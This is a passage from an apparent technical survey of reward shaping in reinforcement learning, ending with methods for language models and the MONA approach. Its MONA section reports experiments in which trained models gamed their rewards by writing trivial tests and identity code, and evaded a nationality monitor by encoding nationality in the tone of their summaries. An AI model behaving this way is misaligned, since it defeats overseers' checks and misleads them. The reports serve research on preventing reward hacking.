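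The earlier tests hadn't revealed the problem because they had used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four squares in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.3, and the adviser gives 1 for every move away from the goal. In the square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, but stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, because it collects 1 on every other step. Over 50 runs, the agent with the learned potential failed to converge to the best policy, even when the researchers raised its initial rate of random actions from 10% to 50%.

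They then corrected the method by adding the current Φ back whenever the agent chooses an action. In the example, this turns 10 and 13 back into 10 and 8. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain this by a time lag between changes in Φ and the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent learned the value of the second action when Φ was −2, so its estimate is 8 + 2 = 10. If Φ has since fallen to −5, the corrected value is 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 8, so the agent undervalues the action the expert recommended.

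### Keeping the advice in a separate value

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), drops the shaping reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the negative of the advice, as before. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to zero over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no direct influence.

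In the grid of four squares, the PIES agent found the best policy with the bad adviser. With the good adviser, it learned faster than an unadvised agent, but the gain was small because the problem is so easy. With good advice on the 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, it beat both the unadvised agent and the agent using the corrected potential.

However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the length of the fade to suit the advice. In the four-square grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't do this. With the longer schedule, bad advice would influence the agent for 50 episodes. The final policy should be the same, but the agent would perform badly for longer. Fading good advice can also have drawbacks, as the PIES agents in Montezuma's Revenge showed.

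PIES resembles action biasing, but it biases the choice by the long-run total of the advice rather than by the predicted next signal. Behboudian and colleagues consider this more general because the agent can consider where the advice leads. For human feedback, Knox and Stone's argument against adding up approval suggests that the predicted next signal is the better choice. Which is better depends on the adviser. A program that rewards each step to the right evaluates only that step, so adding up its signals makes sense. However, the total can also make a loop look attractive while ξ is high.

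### What the adviser still controls

With action biasing, control sharing, Advise and PIES, the agent corrects its estimates of return using only the task reward, so an adviser can't make a bad outcome look good by praising it. But the adviser influences which outcomes the agent experiences, and with Sarsa this affects the estimates too. Suppose a door leads to a room where the best action is worth 10, but the adviser always makes the agent take one worth 2. If there is no discounting and no reward for going through the door, Sarsa learns that going through it is worth 2, because that is the return the agent gets when it follows the adviser. A Q-learning agent could learn the correct value of 10, but only if it sometimes tried the better action.

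When the advice fades, the agent can correct such mistakes if it still explores. Pessimistic starting estimates, which made the trainer's model useful in Mountain Car, make this harder. If the trainer's favourite route has a return of −100, and an untried route would give −90 but is still estimated at −120, the agent will keep following the trainer's route after the trainer's influence has gone, unless a random action reveals the better one. Optimistic estimates would send the agent to the untried route immediately, but they would also make it resist good advice.

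In Knox and Stone's first experiments, the trainers' influence on exploration improved the final result. Almost all the pessimistic combinations that beat Sarsa at the end of 500 episodes also beat unadvised Sarsa agents that had trained on the same objective for twice as long.

Feedback that only guides actions also can't repair a flawed task reward. A trainer can use action biasing during training to stop the car passing within inches of a cyclist. But once her influence fades, the car goes back to choosing actions by the task reward, which doesn't penalise close passes.

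## Letting the task reward set the shaping reward

Action biasing and PIES keep an adviser's signal out of the reward. A designer can also put the signal into the reward and use the task reward to decide whether to keep it. This takes two levels of learning. At the inner level, an agent maximises a training reward that may contain any bonus. At the outer level, another process compares training rewards by how much task reward the resulting agents collect, and keeps the best. The designer doesn't have to prove that a bonus is harmless, because the outer process rejects a bonus that sends the agent round in circles and so earns it little task reward.

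### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal definition. Take a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, and a distribution of environments it might face. An agent that learns from reward function r in one of these environments produces a history h, and a fitness function F̂ gives that history a score. The optimal reward function r\* is the r in the set with the highest average score:

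r\* = arg max E[F̂(h)]

The agent never receives F̂, which could be the total task reward over its lifetime. Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, where an animal's fitness depends on its offspring but its own rewards come from things like food and play.

A search of 3,240 reward functions in Hungry Thirsty found the small bonus for quenching thirst described earlier. Only a narrow range of thirst bonuses beat rewards that ignored thirst. Under the best function, a hungry agent received −0.05 when thirsty and −0.01 when not, and a fed agent received 1 or 0.5. An agent that drank forever therefore received a small negative reward on every step. An outer search would reject a reward that favours drinking forever, like the expert's in Booth and colleagues' study, because an agent that only drinks has a fitness near zero.

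In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps, so the task reward was zero whatever it did. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and usually −0.05 otherwise. With this reward, the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty and could start eating as soon as the food appeared.

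### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that because real agents have limited memory, plan only so far ahead and use imperfect models, "they should often be given goals (rewards) that are distinct from the designer's goals". The right reward depends on which of these limits the agent has.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only from the same square and can't remember which corridors it has checked. It can plan any number of steps ahead, using a model built from counts of what followed each action.

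The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The outer search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently. The best combination it found was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
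|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward from the search | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked, rewarded for eating | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird given the designer's own reward did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because of how the task is set up. Once the bird has eaten in one corridor, its counts imply some chance of finding a worm there and give it no reason to look elsewhere. It keeps going back, but no worm can appear there until it has eaten the one in another corridor. The recency reward makes it try another corridor.

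Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped this bird, because its problem is the best plan in its model, and by the theorem a potential over what the bird observes leaves that plan unchanged. Fading the bonus to zero would have brought the problem back. Sorg and colleagues note that work on shaping usually aims to reach good final behaviour sooner, whereas their bird has to keep exploring forever. This is the strongest case for making a bonus a permanent part of the reward.

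The case for a separate reward weakens as the agent improves. In a version where the bird could see the worm, it never had to look more than eight steps ahead. With that much planning, the designer's own reward was as good as any. With less planning, the best reward from the search sometimes helped as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

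### A reward for one world and one learner

The outer process ties the agent's measured behaviour to the task reward, but the agent still maximises the training reward. In the three corridors, a bird that keeps doing what it hasn't done lately soon finds the worm. Suppose the designer moves it to a large field with worms in only one corner. Returning to the same squares every ten steps reduces the recency reward by about 0.1 per step, while a worm every ten steps adds only about 0.015. The bird would get more training reward by roaming the empty part of the field.

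Some fitted rewards do transfer. Sorg and colleagues built two worlds with a central area that the agent's model couldn't represent, because of a dark room in one and a strong fan in the other. In both worlds, the best rewards penalised places where the model's predictions kept failing, so the agent learned to avoid those places. In the windy world, the reward fitted to the dark room led to 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for the reward fitted to the windy world and 0.034 for the designer's reward. But the two worlds had the same kind of difficulty, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

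A fitted reward may also stop working when the learner improves. In the Acrobot task, a Q-learning agent has to swing the tip of a two-link arm above a line as quickly as possible. The best reward from the search was roughly h − 0.1 per step, where h is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. An agent skilled enough to hold the tip at 0.4 would earn 0.3 on every step and, without discounting, have no reason to finish. The reward improved learning over the 50 episodes of the experiment, presumably because the agents never became that skilled.

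The search also takes a lot of computation. Testing all 3,240 rewards in Hungry Thirsty for a single lifetime of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues also had to average over environments and try different learning settings. Such a search makes most sense if many agents will use the resulting reward. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, which uses simulated evolution instead of testing every candidate, suggests that searching may be particularly useful when environments vary or change over time, or when agents have short lives. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, using its experience so far.

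### Learning how much weight a bonus deserves

A designer who already has a bonus can narrow the search to its weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight z vary with the state and action, so the training reward is

R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a)

The inner level adjusts the policy to increase the return from this sum, and the outer level adjusts z to increase the return from R alone. One of their three algorithms repeats these steps:

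1. Run the current policy and record the task rewards and weighted bonuses.
2. Update the policy to increase the return from R + zF.
3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that update.
4. Run the updated policy and record only the task rewards.
5. Change the weights in the direction that would have made the updated policy earn more task reward.

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, with a task reward of 1, and action B, with a task reward of 0 and a misguided bonus of 2. It starts by choosing each half the time. With a simple one-parameter policy and a learning rate of 1, an average update with a bonus weight of z = 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.438. At z = 0.9, the probability would have been 0.450, so the outer level reduces z. Reducing z below zero increases the probability of A further. The same update would raise it to 0.562 at z = 0 and to 0.679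 at z = −1, where the bonus for B has become a penalty.

Hu and colleagues saw this happen in cart-pole, where the task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. They added a harmful shaping reward of −0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction that straightened the pole. All weights started at 1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Agents with the plain shaping reward did badly throughout, as did those using Harutyunyan and colleagues' learned potential. In the version with continuous actions, two of the three new algorithms kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without shaping, and the third kept it up for 130. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. New agents trained with these weights did better than agents trained without shaping.

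This harmful signal was unusually easy to correct because it was a good signal with the wrong sign. Using a single weight for all states made learning even faster in this test. Separate weights were useful when the signal was helpful on one side of the pole and harmful on the other. With random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, all three algorithms reached about 150 steps in the version with discrete actions. This was better than the other shaping methods but below the 170 steps the agent had reached without shaping, so a useless signal still hurt performance even when the algorithms could learn to discount it.

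The outer level also needs task rewards to learn from. If the only reward comes from reaching a goal and the agent never reaches it, every weight appears equally good, and z doesn't change. This problem doesn't arise in cart-pole, because an untrained agent constantly drops the pole. Every round also requires separate runs to measure the task reward, and in the most exact of the three algorithms, the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters. Changing the reward while the agent learns from it can also make learning unstable. Bahrpeyma considers it an open problem how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability.

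An outer process can even remove a bonus that the trainer has good reason to want. Suppose the engineer adds a bonus for giving cyclists plenty of room, but her task reward ignores close passes. If giving cyclists room delays the car and rewards are discounted, the outer process will tend to shrink the bonus or turn it into a penalty.

### Holding an exploration bonus to the task

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses the task reward R as a constraint. The agent maximises its return from R + F, where F is a novelty bonus, but its return from R alone must equal the highest possible. If a designer could enforce this exactly, the bonus would only affect which of the task's optimal policies the agent chose.

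Nobody knows the highest possible return during training, so the method, called EIPO, trains two policies. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

(1 + α)R + F

The number α, which is never negative, rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls when it earns more. If α is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the mixed policy earns 6 while the task-only policy earns 10, α rises to 0.9. The policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from the other's, so the task-only policy can benefit from places the mixed policy reached through curiosity. But the strictness of the constraint depends on how good the task-only policy is, so comparing the two policies won't reveal when both have converged on a mediocre strategy.

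Chen and colleagues tested this on a map with a task reward at the top and objects in a corridor at the bottom. The objects changed places every episode, so they always looked new. Agents with the plain RND bonus stayed in the corridor and did worse than agents without a bonus, while EIPO agents did best. EIPO's α fell for the first half-million steps, which encouraged exploration, and rose after about a million steps, when the agents had found the task reward. Forbes and colleagues mention EIPO as an attempt to deal with the noisy TV problem, the kind of distraction the corridor objects created.

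They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. The probability of scoring higher than an agent trained only on the task reward was 0.49 with the plain bonus and 0.65 with EIPO. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of scoring higher than a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, as it would under a fading schedule, but in Carnival it fell late in training and the score jumped. In games where curiosity already helped, EIPO did about as well as the plain bonus. When EIPO was used with another kind of novelty bonus, its gains were less consistent, so the method may still need tuning for each bonus.

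### A learned shaping reward for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned shaping reward F to this score. For a prompt x and a complete response y, the training reward is

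R(x, y) + 0.3F(x, y)

Chu claims that this leaves the best policy unchanged because F is approximately potential-based. A penalty during training pushes F towards a sum of changes in potential, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Without discounting, the sum comes to

Φ(prompt and complete response) − Φ(prompt alone)

The proof treats this total as independent of the policy, but it depends on the response, which the policy generates. This is the same error as leaving a potential on the final state of an episode. A response can outrank one with a higher base reward if its final potential is high enough. If all final potentials were zero, F would be the same for every response to a prompt and could not change their ranking.

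The required form excludes no shaping reward, because any score for complete responses fits it if the designer uses the score as those responses' potential and sets all other potentials to zero. Chu reports a final penalty of only 0.0034 and concedes that the guarantee is exact only at zero, but even a penalty of zero would not establish the guarantee. The main training objective also works against invariance, because it improves when F separates preferred responses from rejected ones and would not change if F added the same amount to both.

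Chu describes the method as a two-level design in which the inner level runs RLHF on individual tasks. But in the published algorithm, the phase that learns F doesn't train a language model. It fits F to pairs of responses from 64 tasks and then freezes it, so the outer level never measures how a model trained with F behaves.

With LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, F reportedly raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following judged by another language model, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 44.5% to 53.4%. These are averages over three runs with one base model. If the gains hold up, the most likely explanation is that F improves the reward model by changing which responses score best. Chu also claims that F cannot lower expected performance with any base reward, but this relies on the same theorem, so a designer would have to test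 F again with each new reward model.

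## Intermediate rewards in the training of language models

Two-level designs use a task reward to measure whether a bonus helps. For language models that reward is often missing, because nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. In mathematics and programming, software can check the result, but only once the model has written the whole answer. Designers have therefore looked for ways to score a partial answer.

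### The reward model as the objective

In RLHF, the method to which Chu added a learned shaping reward, a reward model learns from people's choices to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, describes the usual training loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same chance, so people's choices determine the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect which responses are best for the language model to give, since the model doesn't choose its prompts.

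The language model π then writes responses of its own and learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π₀ is the model before RLHF, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from it. In theory, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under π₀, with scores of 1 and 0. The best policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

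Unlike a shaping reward, this penalty is designed to change which policy is best, and it stays in place until training ends. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied its effect on a small Transformer that learned to write out paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after the model solved every training problem. The penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

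In action biasing or PIES, a person's feedback helps the agent earn a separate task reward. RLHF, like TAMER, has no separate task reward, so the reward model's score is the objective. If people tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and nothing else in the formula favours correct answers. When people rate single responses, RLHF is also myopic in much the same way as TAMER, because the episode ends after one response and training does not reward a chatbot for setting up a better rating later in the conversation.

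### Paying for steps

A checkable answer provides a separate task reward. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, call this an outcome reward, which is 0 until the agent completes the task and 1 when it does. It is as sparse as the reward in chess. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training on such a reward without the drift penalty has the same loss as ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct attempts. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

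A process reward scores the steps on the way to the answer. When the designer cares only about the answer, it is a shaping reward and has the same problem as plain bonuses. Suppose a judge gives 0.2 for each step it rates as good, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer. A model that solves a problem in three useful steps earns 1.6. A model that writes ten harmless steps, restating the question or recalling well-known facts, can earn 2 from the judge even if its answer is wrong.

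| Response | Outcome reward only | With the sum of the step scores | With the lowest step score | With changes in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps, correct answer | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Ten harmless steps, three useful steps, correct answer | 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Ten harmless steps, wrong answer | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

When the rewards for each step are added up, ten harmless steps followed by a wrong answer can score higher than a correct solution. A text never returns to an earlier state, because every word makes it longer. But padding still lets the model keep collecting reward, as a loop with positive total reward would, until the text reaches its length limit.

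One remedy is to stop adding up the scores. PURE, the method introduced in *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025), credits each step with the lowest score from that step onwards. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding earns no credit. Adding steps that score 0.2 doesn't raise an average if every other step also scores 0.2, but it does if one step is bad. If three steps score 0.2, 0.2 and 0, adding ten harmless steps that score 0.2 raises the average from 0.13 to 0.18, while the minimum stays at 0. But a minimum ignores every step except the worst. If the judge wrongly gives 0 to one step of a correct proof, the good steps before it get no credit, and a response with fewer steps runs less risk of this.

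A designer can also penalise bad steps instead of rewarding good ones. In one of their reward schemes, Wang and colleagues gave the model 1 for reaching the target node and −1 for every move between nodes that the graph doesn't connect. Extra legal moves don't change the total. A path that reaches the target with one illegal move scores 0, while a valid path scores 1. This works because a program can check every move against the graph. A judge of proofs or essays has no equivalent list of legal moves, and the model isn't penalised for any bad step the judge misses.

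Tsao and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add a score for each action, learned from the agent's own record. The score is positive if the action is more common in past successes than in past failures, and negative if it is less common. They prove that the best policy for the total reward is also best for the outcome reward, provided the same action in the same state always has the same result. Appending a word to a text meets that condition. However, the proof uses exact counts of past visits, and almost every long text is new, so in practice a trained classifier has to estimate the scores. The experiments are on robots, where training converged about twice as fast in some cases. Their episodes also have a fixed number of steps, so an agent can't collect more reward by making an episode longer, whereas a language model can do so by writing a longer text.

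### Potentials over unfinished texts

The last column of the table uses potential-based shaping. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and Φ can be the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. Suppose Φ is 0.3 for the prompt and rises to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with the three useful steps. Without discounting, each of these steps earns 0.2, as it did from the judge. Restating the question doesn't change Φ, so it earns nothing. At the end Φ drops to zero, so a correct answer after the third useful step earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The whole solution earns the outcome reward minus the potential of the prompt, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, however much padding it contains.

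The potential's drop to zero at the end matters even more for texts than for grids. On a grid, a plain bonus usually fails to be potential-based because two routes to the same square earn different totals. A text has only one route to it, so the running total of any step scores is a function of the text, and the designer can call that total a potential. In the judge's scheme, the potential is 0.2 times the number of good steps, or 2.6 after thirteen of them. The model keeps the 2.6 unless the designer sets the final potential to zero, in which case the last step subtracts the 2.6 and padding no longer raises the total reward. For texts without discounting, then, all the protection comes from setting the final potential to zero, the condition that was missing from Chu's proof.

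Potentials that meet the condition may have no effect. GRPO and similar methods write several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's total reward with the group's average. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, and each answer is 0.5 above or below it. A potential of 0.3 for the prompt lowers every total by 0.3, to 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The average also falls by 0.3, to 0.2, so each answer is still 0.5 above or below it. The update is therefore the same as before, even though the designer has added a model to evaluate every step.

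The potentials help only if the training code credits each step with the return from that step onwards. This return contains −Φ for the text so far, which acts as a baseline and can make the updates less noisy. Zhao and colleagues instead used a smaller discount for the return than for the shaping reward, but that gives up the guarantee.

### Value models for text

Two papers from 2026 train networks that could supply such potentials. Nikulkov starts from the fact that a standard reward model learns to score only complete responses. Its score in the middle of a response is close to noise. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the score of an unfinished response to equal the expected final score:

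r(x, first k words) = E[r(x, y) | x, first k words]

To do this, he adds two penalties to the usual loss. One grows with the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the gap between neighbouring scores. In RLHF, where the only score comes at the end and there is usually no discounting, the expected final score is the value of the state.

Nikulkov tested whether the models could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. Standard reward models got between 48% and 60% right, depending on their size. The new models got between 58% and 89% right, and their accuracy on complete responses stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the standard models. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers and gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. On ProcessBench, a test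 of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, a version trained only on final answers scored 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best rival trained the same way. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3.

These results show that the scores are informative about quality, but they don't test shaping. In his reinforcement learning experiments, Nikulkov used TCRM in PPO, a common policy-gradient method, as both the reward model and the value model that supplies the baseline. Compared with using separate models, this cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting language model was about as good.

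Anyone who used these scores for shaping would have to set the potential to zero at the end of the text. Otherwise the final score would be counted twice, because the changes in score from word to word add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, and this sum is added to the final score itself. Doubling a reward is normally harmless, but RLHF weighs the reward against the penalty for drift, so doubling r has the same effect as halving β. In the example with two responses and β = 1, it would raise the better response's share from 73% to 88%.

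The network that Zhang and colleagues propose as a potential predicts length, not quality. Every token carries a reward of −(1 − γ), so a text with n tokens still to come has a value of

−(1 − γⁿ)

At γ = 0.99, the true value is −0.63 with 100 tokens to go, −0.10 with 10 to go, and 0 at the end, so it meets the terminal condition by itself. But the network's output always lies strictly between −1 and 0, so the code has to set the last potential to zero.

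A mismatch between discounts would turn a potential that was supposed to carry information about length into a reward for length. If the values are accurate, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) averages 1 − γ, or 0.01 per token. With discounting, these rewards total at most 1. If the training code adds them up without discounting, a 500-token answer receives about 5, five times the reward for a correct answer, and a longer one receives more.

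The gains Zhang and colleagues measured come from using the network while an already trained model generates text. The network raises or lowers the probability of each candidate token according to the value it predicts for that token. This is close to action biasing, because the signal affects which token is chosen without changing any reward. On a test of writing to an exact length, the score of one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.9 to 64.8. When answers to school mathematics problems were held to about 200 tokens, about 63% were correct with this method, compared with 6% when the text was simply cut off after a fixed number of tokens.

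### Rewards for immediate progress

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) is the closest work to a direct test of potential-based process rewards on language-style models. Wu, Wang and Yao state that a process reward is safe when, at every point in an interaction, the actions that are best for the total process reward are among those that are best for the final outcome. The process and outcome rewards can otherwise differ.

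In the task Wu and colleagues used, an agent must identify a hidden item. It can call tools, each of which carries a penalty and returns an uncertain clue, or it can answer and stop. The task is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly. The researchers trained small Transformers on different rewards and measured which of several known policies each one resembled most.

One reward scored each tool call by the immediate gain in confidence minus a penalty for the call, with no credit for what the call made possible later. In a hypothetical example, a model must say whether two coins show the same side, and each look at a coin subtracts 0.05 from its score. A guess is right half the time. Looking at one coin leaves the chance of a correct guess at 0.5, so the immediate score for that look is −0.05, and a model trained on immediate scores will guess. Looking at both coins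 and answering correctly scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The actual models trained on immediate scores made the same kind of mistake and behaved most like a rule that looks one call ahead, while the models trained on the outcome behaved most like the best policy.

Wu and colleagues also tried a potential-based process reward with a small fixed disturbance that changed the individual step rewards but not the ranking of actions. Those models stayed close to the best policy, as the theorem predicts. In another test, they gradually raised the discount factor from 0 to 1, so that later progress counted more towards earlier calls. Somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the trained models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best policy. By 0.95, the process-optimal action was not wrong for the outcome in any test situation, and further increases made almost no difference.

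The comparison between outcome and immediate rewards gave the same pattern with a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that read about the tools in ordinary sentences. The potential-based reward wasn't part of that test. In the small models, it kept the best behaviour intact, which was the purpose of the control, but it didn't beat the outcome reward. The control used a disturbance that the researchers had designed to be harmless, not the undesigned errors that a learned judge makes.

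In the coin example, full credit gives the first look −0.05 and the second 0.45, which add up to 0.4, the advantage of looking twice over guessing. Changes in confidence have to be added up to the end because each covers only its own step. But if approval already takes the future into account, an agent that adds it up counts the future many times over. TAMER avoided this by making the agent myopic, and one method for language models now does the same for safety.

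### MONA: training one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider agents that find plans their overseers don't understand. They define multi-step reward hacking as getting a high return from an undesired plan in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. An overseer who scores each step separately may see nothing wrong with any of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning will still find the plan, because it passes the reward for the last step back to the first.

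MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step i, the agent chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Each action's reward is the environment's immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards are not counted. The training code splits every episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary update. A step can be as large as a complete response from a language model.

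Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval as a kind of reward shaping. It is folded into the training reward but can't accumulate, because the agent's horizon is one step. If the approval equals the next state's value under the best policy, the immediate reward plus the approval is the optimal action value, and the agent behaves optimally. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume exact values, but they show that a one-step horizon doesn't by itself prevent good long-term behaviour.

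Farquhar and colleagues prove that the restriction also limits which states and rewards the agent has an incentive to control. An ordinary agent has this incentive for all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent has it only for those of the current step. The current step's rewards include the approval, so a MONA agent can still gain by making a bad action look good.

### Three experiments and one that failed

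In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the reward for the code depended on how many of these tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated consistently after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical, correct tests that used an already sorted list, and then wrote code that passed them all by returning its input unchanged.

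The MONA model got the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not affect how it learned to write tests. It collected less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, and this result was consistent across ten runs. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they suspect that this affected what it explored.

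The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. A model summarised a loan application, a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, and the model then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model received a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

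The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information, and the swap didn't affect it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone, so pressure from the monitor doesn't explain why it hid the information. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

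In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra moves always subtract less than the second box adds. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, it learned to block the camera. An agent that had already learned to cheat went back to pushing in one box when trained with MONA.

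The approval in this experiment came from a program that already knew the intended behaviour, with random noise added to imitate an imperfect overseer. Noisier approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, but there was usually some longer horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. The safe horizon was longer when cheating required more boxes to block the camera, but a designer with a real task doesn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes.

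In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected two agents in repeated auctions to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning and to compete under MONA. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so both methods ended in competition.

### Where approval comes from, and its price

MONA protects against long plans only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. Many automatic methods for scoring steps don't meet this condition, because they complete the text from each step and check how often the answer is right. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality again determined the decisions. A potential that estimates the chance of a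 correct answer preserves the best policy under a given outcome reward, but using an estimate fitted to such outcomes as approval in MONA would reintroduce the same flaws.

An agent trained with MONA can still do something undesired within a single step. In the programming task, the model could use its second step to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Training a chatbot with MONA wouldn't stop it flattering users either. A designer can choose smaller steps that the overseer can judge more reliably, but then the overseer has to supply more of the agent's foresight.

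This is also why MONA can reduce performance. Suppose an overseer expects 5 from a familiar plan and 3 from a strange one that would actually bring 10. An ordinary agent can discover the 10 by trying the strange plan. A MONA agent learns to choose the familiar plan, even if the strange one succeeds when tried. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. In January 2025, the researchers concluded that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised more monitoring first.

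*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) suggests how much performance MONA can lose when the overseer is itself a learned model. It confirms from the published data that ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. It then replaces the perfect approval with models trained to predict it. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Because the agent mostly failed to push any box into the hole, its cheating rate of zero is not very informative. These were small pilot runs on one toy problem, and more training might close much of the gap.

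## When the task reward is not what the trainer wants

Potential-based shaping, two-level designs and action biasing all protect the task reward, so they don't help when that reward leaves out something the trainer wants. For example, an engineer's self-driving car might earn the full 100 for a drive on which it passes within inches of a cyclist. Correcting the reward may not be enough either, because a car that scores well throughout training may have learned something that only coincided with the reward there, and may behave differently on other roads.

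### The written reward as evidence of intent

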